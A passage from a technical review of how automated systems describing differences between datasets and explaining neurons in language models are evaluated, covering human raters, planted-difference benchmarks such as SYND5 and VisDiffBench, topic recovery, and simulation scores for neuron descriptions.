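| Crowd workers | 1.56 | 1.44 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Claude 1.3 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

All five types of evaluator favoured the candidates written with the goal, but the evidence from crowd workers and GPT-3.5-turbo is weak, with p-values of about 0.04 and 0.05. The rank correlations in the last column, which measure how similarly two raters order the candidates, show a larger problem. They averaged 0.71 between pairs of authors but only 0.10 between crowd workers and authors, so the two groups barely agreed about which candidates were relevant. They could still reach the same overall conclusion because averaging hundreds of ratings can reveal a tendency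 too small to see in any single rating. Even in 2023, GPT-4 was a better substitute for the authors than the crowd workers were.

The authors' ratings may be wrong. They wrote the goals themselves, after reading papers and guessing what specialists in each field would want to know, so they were judging each description's relevance on behalf of an imagined user.

### Novelty and helpfulness

The same three authors rated the 400 candidates for novelty and significance. A description was novel if it would be hard to think of within five minutes without seeing the data. For example, negative airline reviews will obviously "contain more negative language" (a novelty rating of 0), but few people would guess that they "mention a language barrier with the crew members" (a rating of 2). A description was significant if it was worth acting on, such as a complaint that a tool arrived without its wrench.

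Giving the proposer the goal raised average novelty from 0.97 to 1.24 and average significance from 1.05 to 1.56. Raters agreed less on these scales than on relevance, with kappas of 0.37 for novelty and 0.46 for significance. They assumed that each description was true. Zhong and colleagues note that a claim of faster-than-light travel would be meaningful if true, however implausible. Highly rated descriptions therefore still need a separate test of validity.

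Movva and colleagues had three researchers in computational science, none of them an author, rate descriptions for helpfulness and interpretability, and took the majority vote. The raters saw only descriptions that had already predicted the outcome to a statistically significant degree on held-out headlines or speeches in Congress. Of the 30 descriptions from the sparse autoencoder method, the raters found 24 helpful, 29 interpretable, and 23 both. The next best method, BERTopic, which groups texts by topic and labels the groups, had seven that were both.

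The gap between 23 and 7 arises mostly because fewer of BERTopic's descriptions passed the earlier statistical test. BERTopic had only 11 significant descriptions on these two datasets, and raters found 64% of them helpful, against 77% for the sparse autoencoder method. With so few descriptions, a difference of 13 percentage points could easily be chance. In the later paper *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown patterns, and write that raters found this method's hypotheses more helpful than those of other methods. The counts show that the method produced a larger number of helpful descriptions than BERTopic, but they don't clearly show that each description was more likely to be helpful.

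Movva and colleagues judged novelty against earlier research instead of human opinion. An earlier study had listed 300 short phrases that mark Republican or Democratic speeches. Of 33 significant descriptions from the new method, 28 still helped to predict the speaker's party when the analysis also included counts of those phrases. On the headlines, all 15 significant descriptions remained significant after the researchers accounted for five hypotheses from an earlier study. This test is stricter than a rater's guess about what is surprising, but it measures added predictive power rather than surprise, so a description can pass it and still be obvious to anyone who follows politics.

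### Limits of human judges

Some descriptions need a specialist to judge them. Zhong and colleagues give the example of whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable", which they would trust only legal experts to decide. They avoided such descriptions when they chose the 21 findings to send to crowd workers, so those results don't show how well the system performs on law or medicine. Apart from machine learning, they had no research expertise in most of the fields their problems came from.

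Raters can disagree about ordinary words too. In 2022 Zhong and colleagues cited research showing that people from different social backgrounds disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. Suppose one group of raters counts mild swearing as offensive and another does not, and two corpora differ only in how much mild swearing they contain. For "is offensive", V will be positive with the first group and zero with the second, though neither group has made a mistake. Averaging the ratings hides such disagreement, because a text scores 0.5 both when all three raters are neutral and when one is certain it fits, one is certain it doesn't and one is neutral.

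Stereotypes are harder to deal with than disagreements over words, because all the raters may share them. The D5 crowd workers judged each happy moment without being told the writer's sex. Many such texts reveal it anyway, for instance by mentioning a husband, so withholding it only partly protects against raters who associate women with family. Researchers could check for this by changing such details in the texts and seeing whether the raters' judgements change.

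Crowd workers may also pass the work to a language model. This concern was one reason Zhong and colleagues featured their own relevance ratings in the main results. They cited a 2023 study by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, which found that crowd workers widely used language models for tasks that involved producing text. The D5 workers only chose from six answers, so that finding does not show that they did the same, but nothing in the task would have stopped them. The entry test would do little to prevent this, because its questions were easy for anyone who had read the instructions, and a capable model could probably pass it.

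If many workers did this, V would partly measure a model's judgements, and checking the verifier's V′ against V would mean comparing one model with another. If both models misread a description in the same way, their agreement would look like human confirmation.

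## Planting a known difference and seeing whether the system finds it

Researchers can use held-out data and human raters to test the descriptions a system reports, but not to find out whether it missed the main difference between two collections. To measure what a system misses, they need collections with a known difference. They make or choose two such collections, run the system without giving it the answer, and compare its output with a reference description of the difference.

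### One SYND5 problem

Zhong and colleagues built SYND5, a benchmark of this kind, to test D5. They had GPT-4 and Claude write 54,000 texts, each with a random topic, genre and language, such as a French rap about a sports team recruiting athletes. They then assembled 300 problems from these texts. Each problem has a wanted difference, which fits the stated goal, and a distractor, a more obvious difference of another kind.

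In the earlier example, sports versus art is the wanted difference and English versus French is the distractor. Each corpus contains ten texts. The researchers randomly set the strength of the wanted difference to 60%, 80% or 100%. At 60%, six of the English texts are about sports and six of the French texts are about art.

Suppose that none of the French texts is about sports and that the proposer writes these three candidates:

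| Candidate | True in A | True in B | V | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is in English" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | No |
| "is sports-related" | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| "is about a sports team recruiting new members" | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | No, only related |

The verifier isn't given the goal. It computes V′ for each candidate, and the system outputs the one with the highest value. A perfect verifier would therefore give "is in English" the highest value, and the system would fail. The system can succeed only if the proposer uses the goal to leave language out of its list. The verifier can then pick the right description of the topic.

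Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and an older model, text-davinci-003, as proposers, with and without the goal and the verifier. Another model, Claude 1.3, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The last column also counts answers that were only related to it:

| Proposer | Goal | Verifier | Same meaning | Same or related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | 27% | 53% |
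| GPT-4 | Yes | No | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | 15% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | No | No | 5% | 24% |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | Yes | 12% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | No | 4% | 24% |
| text-davinci-003 | No | Yes | 2% | 23% |
| text-davinci-003 | No | No | 1% | 16% |

Without a verifier, the system outputs a random candidate, which matched the reference about 8% of the time when GPT-4 knew the goal. Choosing candidates by V′ raised this to 27%. With 300 problems, the margin of error on the 27% is about five percentage points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

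GPT-4's lead over text-davinci-003 shrinks from 15 points to 7 when related answers count. The older model often found the right subject but described it too broadly or too narrowly. The cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo matched GPT-4's score of 27%.

The system scored 27% with only one attempt at each problem, and many of the topics were narrow. When Zhong and colleagues built similar problems from *New York Times* articles, with broad topics such as politics and the arts, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 61% and GPT-4 scored 55%. The absolute scores therefore depend heavily on how the researchers choose the references. The comparisons between versions of the system are more dependable, because the goal and the verifier helped on both sets of problems.

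However, SYND5 is a poor test of scale. It has only ten texts per corpus, while the real problems that Zhong and colleagues collected average 17,000, and the reason for having a verifier is to handle large corpora.

### Pairs of image sets

Dunlap and colleagues made a similar benchmark for VisDiff, VisDiffBench, with 187 pairs of image sets. For 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote two phrases that differed in one respect, and the researchers downloaded the top 100 images for each phrase from Bing. They took the other 37 pairs from two existing datasets that vary the style or setting of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

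GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving 1 for a full match with the reference, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Top-1 accuracy is the average grade of the highest-ranked description, and top-5 accuracy uses the best grade among the first five.

| Pairs | Example | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50) | Dogs or cats playing in a park | 88% | 99% |
| Medium (50) | SUVs or sedans on a road | 75% | 86% |
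| Hard (50) | People practising yoga or meditating in the mountains | 61% | 80% |
| Style and setting (37) | Origami or ordinary photographs | 78% | 96% |

Because partial matches earn half marks, VisDiff could have scored its 61% on the hard pairs by fully matching only 42% of the references and partly matching another 38%.

People did not find the task easy either. Three annotators looked at each pair and wrote their own descriptions, usually one or two, before seeing the reference. They judged that one of their descriptions matched the reference 76% of the time. VisDiff's top-1 accuracy averages about 75% over all 187 pairs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the annotators graded their own answers and VisDiff's score includes half marks, but they suggest that 100% is an unrealistic target.

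The annotators also checked the references and accepted 96% as correct and 93% as the best description of the difference. A few of VisDiff's apparent mistakes may therefore be faults in the benchmark. Image searches are unreliable. For example, a search for a cat to the left of a dog often returns pictures with the cat on the right.

Knowing the answer also lets researchers trace which step caused a failure. In VisDiff, a captioning model, BLIP-2, describes each image in about 41 characters, and GPT-4 proposes differences using only the captions. VisDiff failed to distinguish buttercream-topped cupcakes from fondant-topped ones because the captions were too generic to mention the topping. Without that detail, neither GPT-4 nor the verifier could have recovered the right answer.

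Removing the verifier made less difference here than in SYND5, lowering top-1 accuracy on the hard pairs from 61% to 54%, though the choice of verifier also matters. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that GPT-4 tends to list the most striking differences first, whereas D5 without its verifier picks a candidate at random.

### Mixing the sets until they are the same

In the basic benchmark, every image in a set is supposed to fit its phrase. Real collections are rarely so cleanly divided, so Dunlap and colleagues swapped some images between the two sets of each hard pair. They call the remaining separation "purity". At 100% purity they swap nothing, and at 0% they swap half the images, which gives both sets the same mixture.

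At 40% purity, a set that began as all yoga contains 70% yoga and 30% meditation, and the other set contains the reverse. The reference description then has a V of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. VisDiff's top-1 accuracy fell only from 63% to 49%, so it tolerates some noise, but 0.40 is still a large difference. The finding about legroom in airline reviews had a V of 0.16, which would correspond to a purity of 16%.

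At 0% purity, accuracy was close to zero. This is a useful control because a system could do well on the unmixed sets without comparing them. If one set contains only people doing yoga, a system that looks only at that set and writes "people practising yoga" will match the reference. At 0% purity, half the images still show yoga, so that system would often give the same answer and receive credit for a difference that no longer exists. VisDiff received almost no credit, so its success on the original sets must depend on the contrast between them. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the near-zero accuracy to VisDiff's significance test.

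The control does not show that VisDiff reports no difference when none exists, because an answer such as "blurry photographs" would also score zero for not matching the reference. To measure false alarms, the researchers would have to count how often VisDiff reports any description for two equivalent sets. SYND5 can't be used for this, since its corpora always differ completely in the distractor and by at least 60% in the wanted difference.

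### Recovering several topics at once

SYND5 and VisDiffBench each plant one reference per problem. Movva and colleagues tested whether their method, HypotheSAEs, could recover several from a single label. The method has three steps:

1. **Learn features.** An existing model turns each text into an embedding, e, which is a list of 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder converts e into a longer or shorter list of activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. It then uses them to build an approximation, ê. Training reduces the squared error ‖e − ê‖², which forces the few active units to carry as much information about the text as possible.
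2. **Select features.** A regression predicts the outcome y from the activations Z. It chooses coefficients β to minimise (1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁, where N is the number of texts and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A yes-or-no outcome needs a different error term but the same penalty. A larger λ pushes more coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust it until the desired number of features, H, remains.
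3. **Describe features.** GPT-4o writes three candidate descriptions of each remaining feature. GPT-4o-mini acts as the verifier, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest F1.

Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on about 12,000 Wikipedia articles and 21,000 congressional bills that people had sorted into detailed topics. They labelled a text 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common topics and 0 otherwise. HypotheSAEs received the texts and labels, but not the topics, and had to produce five descriptions. A harder version with the Wikipedia articles had 15 topics to recover.

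The descriptions come in no particular order, so the researchers first have to match them to the reference topics. They mark which of 2,000 held-out texts each description and each topic is true of, then calculate the correlation between every description and every topic. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The one-to-one rule prevents a single broad description from being matched to several topics.

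Two measures then score each pair. F1 compares the texts that fit the description with the texts that belong to the reference topic. Surface similarity compares only the wording, with GPT-4o giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for related and 0 for different. The five Wikipedia pairs show how they differ:

| Reference topic | Description found | F1 | Surface similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of *The Simpsons* | "episodes of The Simpsons television show" | 0.92 | 1.0 |
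| Roads in the north-eastern US | "a New York State Route" | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | "hurricanes or tropical storms" | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Musicians, groups and composers | "a rock band or a musical act" | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| Battles since 1800 | "a historical battle" | 0.36 | 0.5 |

A description can do well on wording and badly on the data, or the reverse. GPT-4o treated the cyclone description as equivalent to the reference, although it leaves out the word "Atlantic". Its F1 is low, probably because it also matches articles about storms in other oceans. The roads description is worded too narrowly, but its F1 is fairly high, presumably because many of the articles in that category are about New York.

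### Comparison with the earlier Berkeley method

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with BERTopic, HypoGeniC and NLParam. HypoGeniC repeatedly shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Zhong, Wang and colleagues designed NLParam, an earlier Berkeley method, to make the parameters of a statistical model readable (*Explaining Datasets in Words*, 2024).

NLParam treats each description as a feature that equals 1 where the description is true and 0 where it is false, and looks for the set of descriptions that best fits the data. Because a phrase can't be adjusted gradually, the system first replaces each one with a list of numbers that can. It then asks a language model to describe the texts that score highest on that list. Finally, it repeatedly removes the least useful description and searches for a better one.

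Each cell below gives F1, then surface similarity:

| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.78 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
| NLParam | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.50 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.30 |

HypotheSAEs has the highest F1 on all three tasks, but it leads BERTopic by only 0.02 on the bills, where BERTopic's wording was closer to the references. In their abstract, Movva and colleagues claim an improvement of "at least +0.06 in F1". That is true of the average over the three tasks (0.57 against 0.51), but not of every task.

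The HypotheSAEs team ran this comparison themselves. To make it fair, they gave every method the same embeddings and, with minor exceptions, the same language models. They also let the slower methods use up to 50 times as much computing time and money as their own. But because the task uses a single label that combines several unrelated topics, it may favour HypotheSAEs and BERTopic, which sort the texts by subject before using the label. NLParam and HypoGeniC start from the label, and both did much worse.

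NLParam did better in its developers' own tests. Zhong and colleagues had it sort 2,048 texts from each of five datasets into clusters, then compared its descriptions of the clusters with known topics. Its F1 averaged 0.64, compared with 0.27 for asking a language model for descriptions. It scored 0.51 on Wikipedia articles and 0.45 on bills, well above the 0.15 to 0.32 that Movva and colleagues reported, even though it used weaker language models. But Zhong and colleagues wanted descriptions that covered the entire dataset, whereas Movva and colleagues wanted a few detailed topics hidden behind one label. This difference makes it misleading to compare the two sets of NLParam scores, or to conclude that NLParam's 0.51 beats HypotheSAEs' 0.47 on 15 Wikipedia topics.

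Even within one paper, F1 scores depend on the number of topics. A useless description that is true of every text has perfect recall, and its precision equals the topic's share of the data. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40 with four equally common topics, and about 0.09 with 21. Simple prompting scored 0.43 on a news dataset with four topics, which may be little better than the score of a useless description.

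A sensible answer can also get an intermediate score. On a dataset of encyclopaedia entries, the reference had separate topics for plants and animals, but NLParam merged them into "a specific species of plant or animal". If a description covers two equally large topics perfectly, its precision for either one is 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 0.67. NLParam scored close to this, with 0.68 for plants and 0.65 for animals.

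### Judging whether two descriptions match

Most of these scores rely on a language model to compare two phrases. For SYND5, replacing Claude with text-davinci-003 as the judge lowered the best accuracy from 27% to 23% but did not change which version of D5 scored best.

To test their judge, GPT-4, Dunlap and colleagues had four annotators grade 200 of the descriptions. GPT-4's grades had a correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average grade. The correlation was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.27 for BERTScore, the similarity measure that had barely distinguished good descriptions from bad ones in 2022.

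A correlation of 0.80 still leaves room for many wrong grades. It also does not measure whether GPT-4 is too generous overall, because adding the same amount to every grade would not change the correlation. The researchers would need to compare GPT-4's average grade with the annotators' average to detect this.

Judging the answers is hard because the judge has to consider both sets, not just compare the answer with one phrase. For example, when the sets were "green apples in a basket" and "red apples in a basket", VisDiff answered "green apples". GPT-4 gave the answer half a mark, though Dunlap and colleagues thought it deserved a full one. The instructions told GPT-4 to give partial credit to any answer broader than the correct difference, and "green apples" is broader than "green apples in a basket". But both sets had baskets, so colour was the only difference.

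VisDiffBench is also somewhat circular. GPT-4 wrote the phrases behind most of the pairs, proposed VisDiff's descriptions and graded them, so the scores may be biased towards its own way of describing things. The effect appears to be small on the hard pairs, where using GPT-3.5 as the proposer lowered the score from 61% to 60%. The drop was larger on the easy and medium pairs, at seven and eight points, but that may be because GPT-4 was the better proposer.

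F1 is based on which texts the phrases fit, so it doesn't require comparing the phrases themselves. But a model has to judge that fit too, so a poor F1 may come from the verifier's errors rather than a bad description.

### Cleaner than real data

More recent tests use stronger judges and smaller planted patterns. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average surface similarity of 0.75 for known differences between film genres and 0.80 for differences in tone, with GPT-5 as the judge. In a harder test, the researchers hid ten texts with unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their sparse autoencoder method found the combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts. These combinations are closer to the rare patterns that users might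 want to find, but the researchers still had a language model write the planted texts to make each combination clear.

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines seven real-world tasks and five synthetic ones, spread over 194 datasets. It measures how many known hypotheses a method discovers and, separately, how useful its hypotheses are and how well they generalise. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) argues that controlled synthetic data simplifies real observations, and instead draws 300 tasks from 244 scientific papers and 150 datasets. Real data makes a test more realistic, but researchers can't be sure that their list of correct answers is complete.

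Even planted data can contain differences that are missing from the reference list. Bing's photographs of Rolex and Omega watches may also differ in lighting or background, and a system that correctly reports this will get no credit. Movva and colleagues partly allowed for such answers by also measuring how well each method's descriptions jointly predicted the label, whether or not they matched a reference. With 15 Wikipedia topics, NLParam's AUROC on this measure was 0.77 (chance is 0.5), close to BERTopic's 0.79, although its F1 was less than half of BERTopic's. Some of the descriptions counted as failures must therefore have contained information about the label.

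*Searching for What Matters* (2026) deals with this problem more directly, though for tables of numbers and categories instead of text. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, contains 351 planted hypotheses in 15 simulated datasets of one to ten million rows. One hypothesis is that customers are six percentage points more likely to leave if their last purchase was over 47 days ago. Because the researchers control the simulation, they can test any proposed hypothesis, planted or not, by changing the relevant variable, rerunning the simulation and measuring the effect on the outcome.

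A true hypothesis that nobody planted therefore counts towards precision, but recall measures only how many of the planted hypotheses the system found. A claimed effect must normally be within 10% of the real one, so in the example above the system would have to claim an increase of between 5.4 and 6.6 points.

The best system had a precision of 0.47, a recall of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.49, compared with an F1 of 0.35 for the strongest alternative. In most failures, the system identified a relevant variable but got the shape of the relationship or the conditions wrong. Text benchmarks cannot rerun the world like this, but they could measure V for every unmatched description before counting it as an error.

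## Scoring a neuron description by predicting the neuron's activity

SYND5 and VisDiffBench depend on right answers fixed in advance, which nobody has for the neurons in a trained language model. Researchers therefore score a neuron's description by how well it predicts the neuron's recorded activations. A model called the simulator makes these predictions from the description, and the simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

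### OpenAI's method from 2023

OpenAI published this method in May 2023, using GPT-4 as both the proposer and the simulator. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron's activation was especially high. The researchers had set negative activations to zero and rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short description. In a separate step, it received only that description and a new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token, from 0 to 10.

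Most neurons are inactive on most texts, so a random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts with high activations (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*).

The scores were low, averaging 0.151. Only a little over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had a description that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

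A low score can mean that the description is bad, or that no short description would fit because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. To separate these explanations, OpenAI looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, by repeatedly writing a description of a combination and then adjusting the combination to fit it. In layer 10, these combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. This suggests that much of the reason single neurons score low is that they are hard to describe, although the procedure adjusted each combination to raise the same score that OpenAI reported.

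OpenAI also tested whether correlation was a reasonable thing to measure. A more direct test replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the model runs, and measures how far the model's output changes:

Ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations ÷ change in output with the neuron's average activation)

The score is 1 if the predictions can replace the neuron without changing the output, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. Scoring this way takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy. The researchers also worried that a description might help GPT-4 predict activations in ways people could not follow, so they checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

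### A correlation on six tokens

Suppose a neuron fires on fragments containing "ab", and its description is "fragments containing 'ab'". An invented text splits into the six tokens below, and the simulator predicts an activation of 9 for each fragment that fits the description.

| Token | Real | Predicted | Real minus its mean (2) | Predicted minus its mean (3) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
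| The | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| lab | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| was | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| not | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| st | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| able | 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The products add up to 72. The squares of the fourth column add up to 56 and those of the fifth to 108. The Pearson correlation is:

r = 72 ÷ √(56 × 108) ≈ 0.93

The score drops slightly because the simulator predicted equal activations on "lab" and "able" when the real ones were 8 and 4. Predicting 4.5 for both instead of 9 would not have changed the score, since correlation ignores the overall scale. The score therefore measures whether a description predicts where a neuron is more or less active, but not how strongly it fires.

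A wrong description can also score well on a text this short. Given "places where scientists work", the simulator might predict 9 on "lab" and 0 on every other token. The correlation would still be 0.88, because "lab" accounts for most of the variation. The mistake would show up only on other texts that contain "cab" and "stable" but don't mention laboratories.

### Transluce's pipeline

In 2024, Choi and colleagues still used a simulator but changed most other parts of the method. They cut a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web pages into sequences of up to 95 tokens, then divided these into three equal splits. They took the proposer's excerpts from the training split, used the validation split to choose between candidate descriptions, and kept the test split for checking the chosen ones.

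Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can activate positively or negatively, and both directions can be meaningful. One neuron had its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra", and its most negative on texts about the Pacific Northwest. Choi and colleagues therefore described the two directions separately, which doubled the number of descriptions to 917,504.

The proposer was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. OpenAI's 2023 prompt listed every token next to its activation, which broke up the text. Choi and colleagues kept the text intact and put double curly brackets around the tokens with high activations. They also varied the excerpts and the worked example in the prompt so that repeated attempts would produce different descriptions.

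The researchers first had the proposer, an ordinary GPT-4o-mini, write 50 candidate descriptions for each direction of 2,000 neurons, and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 candidates for each direction of every neuron.

To score a candidate, the researchers took the 20 excerpts from the validation split with the highest activations and added five random ones. The random excerpts lower the scores of descriptions that are too broad, a fault Leo Gao had noticed in GPT-4's explanations during OpenAI's project. The simulator predicted an activation for every token in all 25 excerpts, and the researchers computed one correlation over the whole pool of up to 2,375 tokens. Averaging 25 separate correlations would give a description no credit for predicting that the neuron is inactive throughout an excerpt.

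### Five descriptions of one neuron

The neuron that fires on "ab" fragments is number 8,883 in layer 31, or L31/N8883. Choi and colleagues published five of the candidates for its positive direction:

| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and others | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
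| Specific delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is about 74% for the list of fragments and 8% for the capital letters. The capital-letters description is partly right, since "A" and "B" appear in "LAB", but it probably leads the simulator to predict activations throughout a text written in capitals. The description about stability seems to come from words like "stable", which contain the fragment, but the neuron responds to their spelling rather than their meaning.

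All five descriptions came from the same proposer, and their average score is 0.25. Picking one at random would usually have produced a nearly useless description of this neuron, so the final quality depended heavily on the scoring step.

### Training the simulator

Choi and colleagues had 25 candidate descriptions for every direction, almost 23 million in total, and had to score each one on 25 excerpts. Prompting a large model, as OpenAI had done, would have been too slow and expensive, so Choi's team fine-tuned a much smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to read a description and a text and output a number from 0 to 10 at each token. In one training example, the description is "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications", the text is "Submissions are due September 1st", and the targets are the neuron's real activations on those words.

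The training examples should contain accurate descriptions. Otherwise the model learns to connect phrases with activations that they don't describe. But Choi and colleagues had no large supply of accurate descriptions, and needed a simulator to find them. They got around this by training in two stages:

1. They took 2,109 neurons and paired each excerpt with a randomly chosen candidate description, whether good or bad. This gave about 105,000 examples, which they used to train a rough simulator.
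2. They used the rough simulator to rank the candidates for 2,000 newly sampled neurons, kept only the best description for each direction, and trained the final simulator on about 20,000 examples.

This avoided writing thousands of descriptions by hand, but the rough simulator selected the training data for the final one, so any bias in the rough simulator could carry over.

Scoring the descriptions for the whole model took 2,891 GPU hours and cost $5,174. Writing the candidate descriptions cost another $15,951, for a total of about 4.6 cents per neuron.

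### A contest with a human expert

In 2023, people wrote better neuron descriptions than GPT-4. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 random neurons, choosing one direction at random for each. Four people first described a few neurons, and the one whose descriptions consistently scored higher, an author of the paper, then described all 100. This person saw the same excerpts as the proposer but none of its descriptions.

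The expert could also run the simulator, check the validation score and revise the description. For both sides, the researchers picked the description with the best validation score and then scored it on the test split. They repeated the scoring with a different simulator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted in OpenAI's style instead of fine-tuning.

| Simulator | System | Human expert | System higher on | p-value |
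|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 neurons | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Prompted, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 neurons | 0.02 |

The system scores higher with both simulators. The result with the second simulator matters more because that simulator was not trained on the proposer's descriptions, but the evidence for a difference is much weaker in that case.

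The expert wrote an average of 3.01 descriptions per neuron, and the system wrote 25. But the expert could learn from each score before trying again, while the system's attempts were independent. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and might have done better with more time. The result shows that the whole pipeline outscores a skilled person working quickly, but not that one description from the model is better than one from a person. Choi and colleagues did not report a comparison with equal numbers of attempts.

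A higher score may also make little difference to a reader. For a neuron that fires on texts about reinforcement learning (a way of training AI by reward), the system wrote "technical terms related to reinforcement learning" with three examples, and scored 0.83. The expert wrote "terms related to reinforcement learning" with seven examples, and scored 0.74. Most people would take the two descriptions to mean the same thing, but their scores differ by 0.09, which is more than the average gap in the contest.

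Changing the simulator affected scores far more than changing the author of the descriptions. The same hundred neurons averaged 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with the other. The gap between Transluce's 0.61 and OpenAI's 0.151 therefore doesn't mean that descriptions became four times better. The two projects also studied different models and used different texts.

### Why the best of 25 looks better than it is

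Writing more candidates improves the result partly for a good reason: a larger pool is more likely to contain an accurate description, as with L31/N8883. Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best candidate rose with the number of candidates according to a power law, with most of the gain coming from the first few. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the results for up to 50.

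Luck can also inflate the winning candidate's score, as it can for the winner among the 2022 system's 60 candidates. Suppose all 25 candidates for a neuron have a true score of 0.50, and the choice of excerpts shifts each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured score will average about 0.54, two standard deviations above the true score. With three candidates, the average inflation would be only about 0.017.

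Selection inflates the score less when one candidate is clearly the best. The list of fragments for L31/N8883 scored 0.58 higher than the next candidate, so it would have been picked with almost any set of excerpts, and selection inflated its score only slightly.

Choi and colleagues measured the effect on 100 random neurons. They chose the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron on the validation split, then scored the winners on the test split. The validation and test scores differed by 0.04 on average and were highly correlated. They concluded that this was not a major problem, which seems fair when comparing methods that choose from the same number of candidates, but less safe when one method chooses from 25 and another from one.

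The contest with the expert used test scores, so this inflation doesn't explain the system's win. Most of the other scores in the paper, including the averages for each layer, come from the validation split and are probably a few hundredths too high. Choi and colleagues said they didn't test every neuron because of the cost. They estimated that testing them all would take 116 GPU hours, which is about $200 at the rate they paid for the rest of the scoring.

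### When the simulator and a person read a description differently

Testing on new excerpts can't reveal a simulator that misinterprets a description the same way every time, a risk Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning trains the simulator to predict activations by any means that work, which may include using patterns no person would see. For example, if the proposer often wrote "technical terms" for neurons that fire on brackets in computer code, the simulator would learn to predict high activations on brackets whenever it was given that description. The description would then score well for such a neuron, although a person reading it would look for jargon. Choosing the best of 25 descriptions makes this worse, because those with phrases the simulator has learned to decode are more likely to be chosen.

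The problem is more likely here because the fine-tuned simulator was trained on descriptions from a proposer much like the one it later scored. Choi and colleagues therefore added the prompted simulator to the contest. The results are somewhat reassuring, since switching simulators lowered the system's average by 0.23 and the expert's by 0.21. If the system's score had depended mainly on a private code shared by the proposer and the simulator, its average should have fallen much further than the expert's. But the expert had also revised descriptions to score better with the fine-tuned simulator, so this comparison can't rule out a code that both the system and the expert had learned.

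The researchers also found that neurons with high scores for the system tended to have high scores for the expert. They say this does not guarantee that the simulator reads descriptions as people do. A direct test would be to give people the descriptions, ask them to predict the activations, and compare their predictions with the simulator's. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting such predictions to train a better simulator.

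### Texts that activate the neuron weakly

Four fifths of the scoring excerpts are the ones with the highest activations in the split. A description can fit these perfectly and still be useless for the much larger number of texts that activate the neuron moderately. Choi and colleagues found neurons whose descriptions were about the Bible but which were active on unrelated texts. When they traced a model's behaviour to particular neurons, the relevant activations were sometimes below the range that the neurons' descriptions covered.

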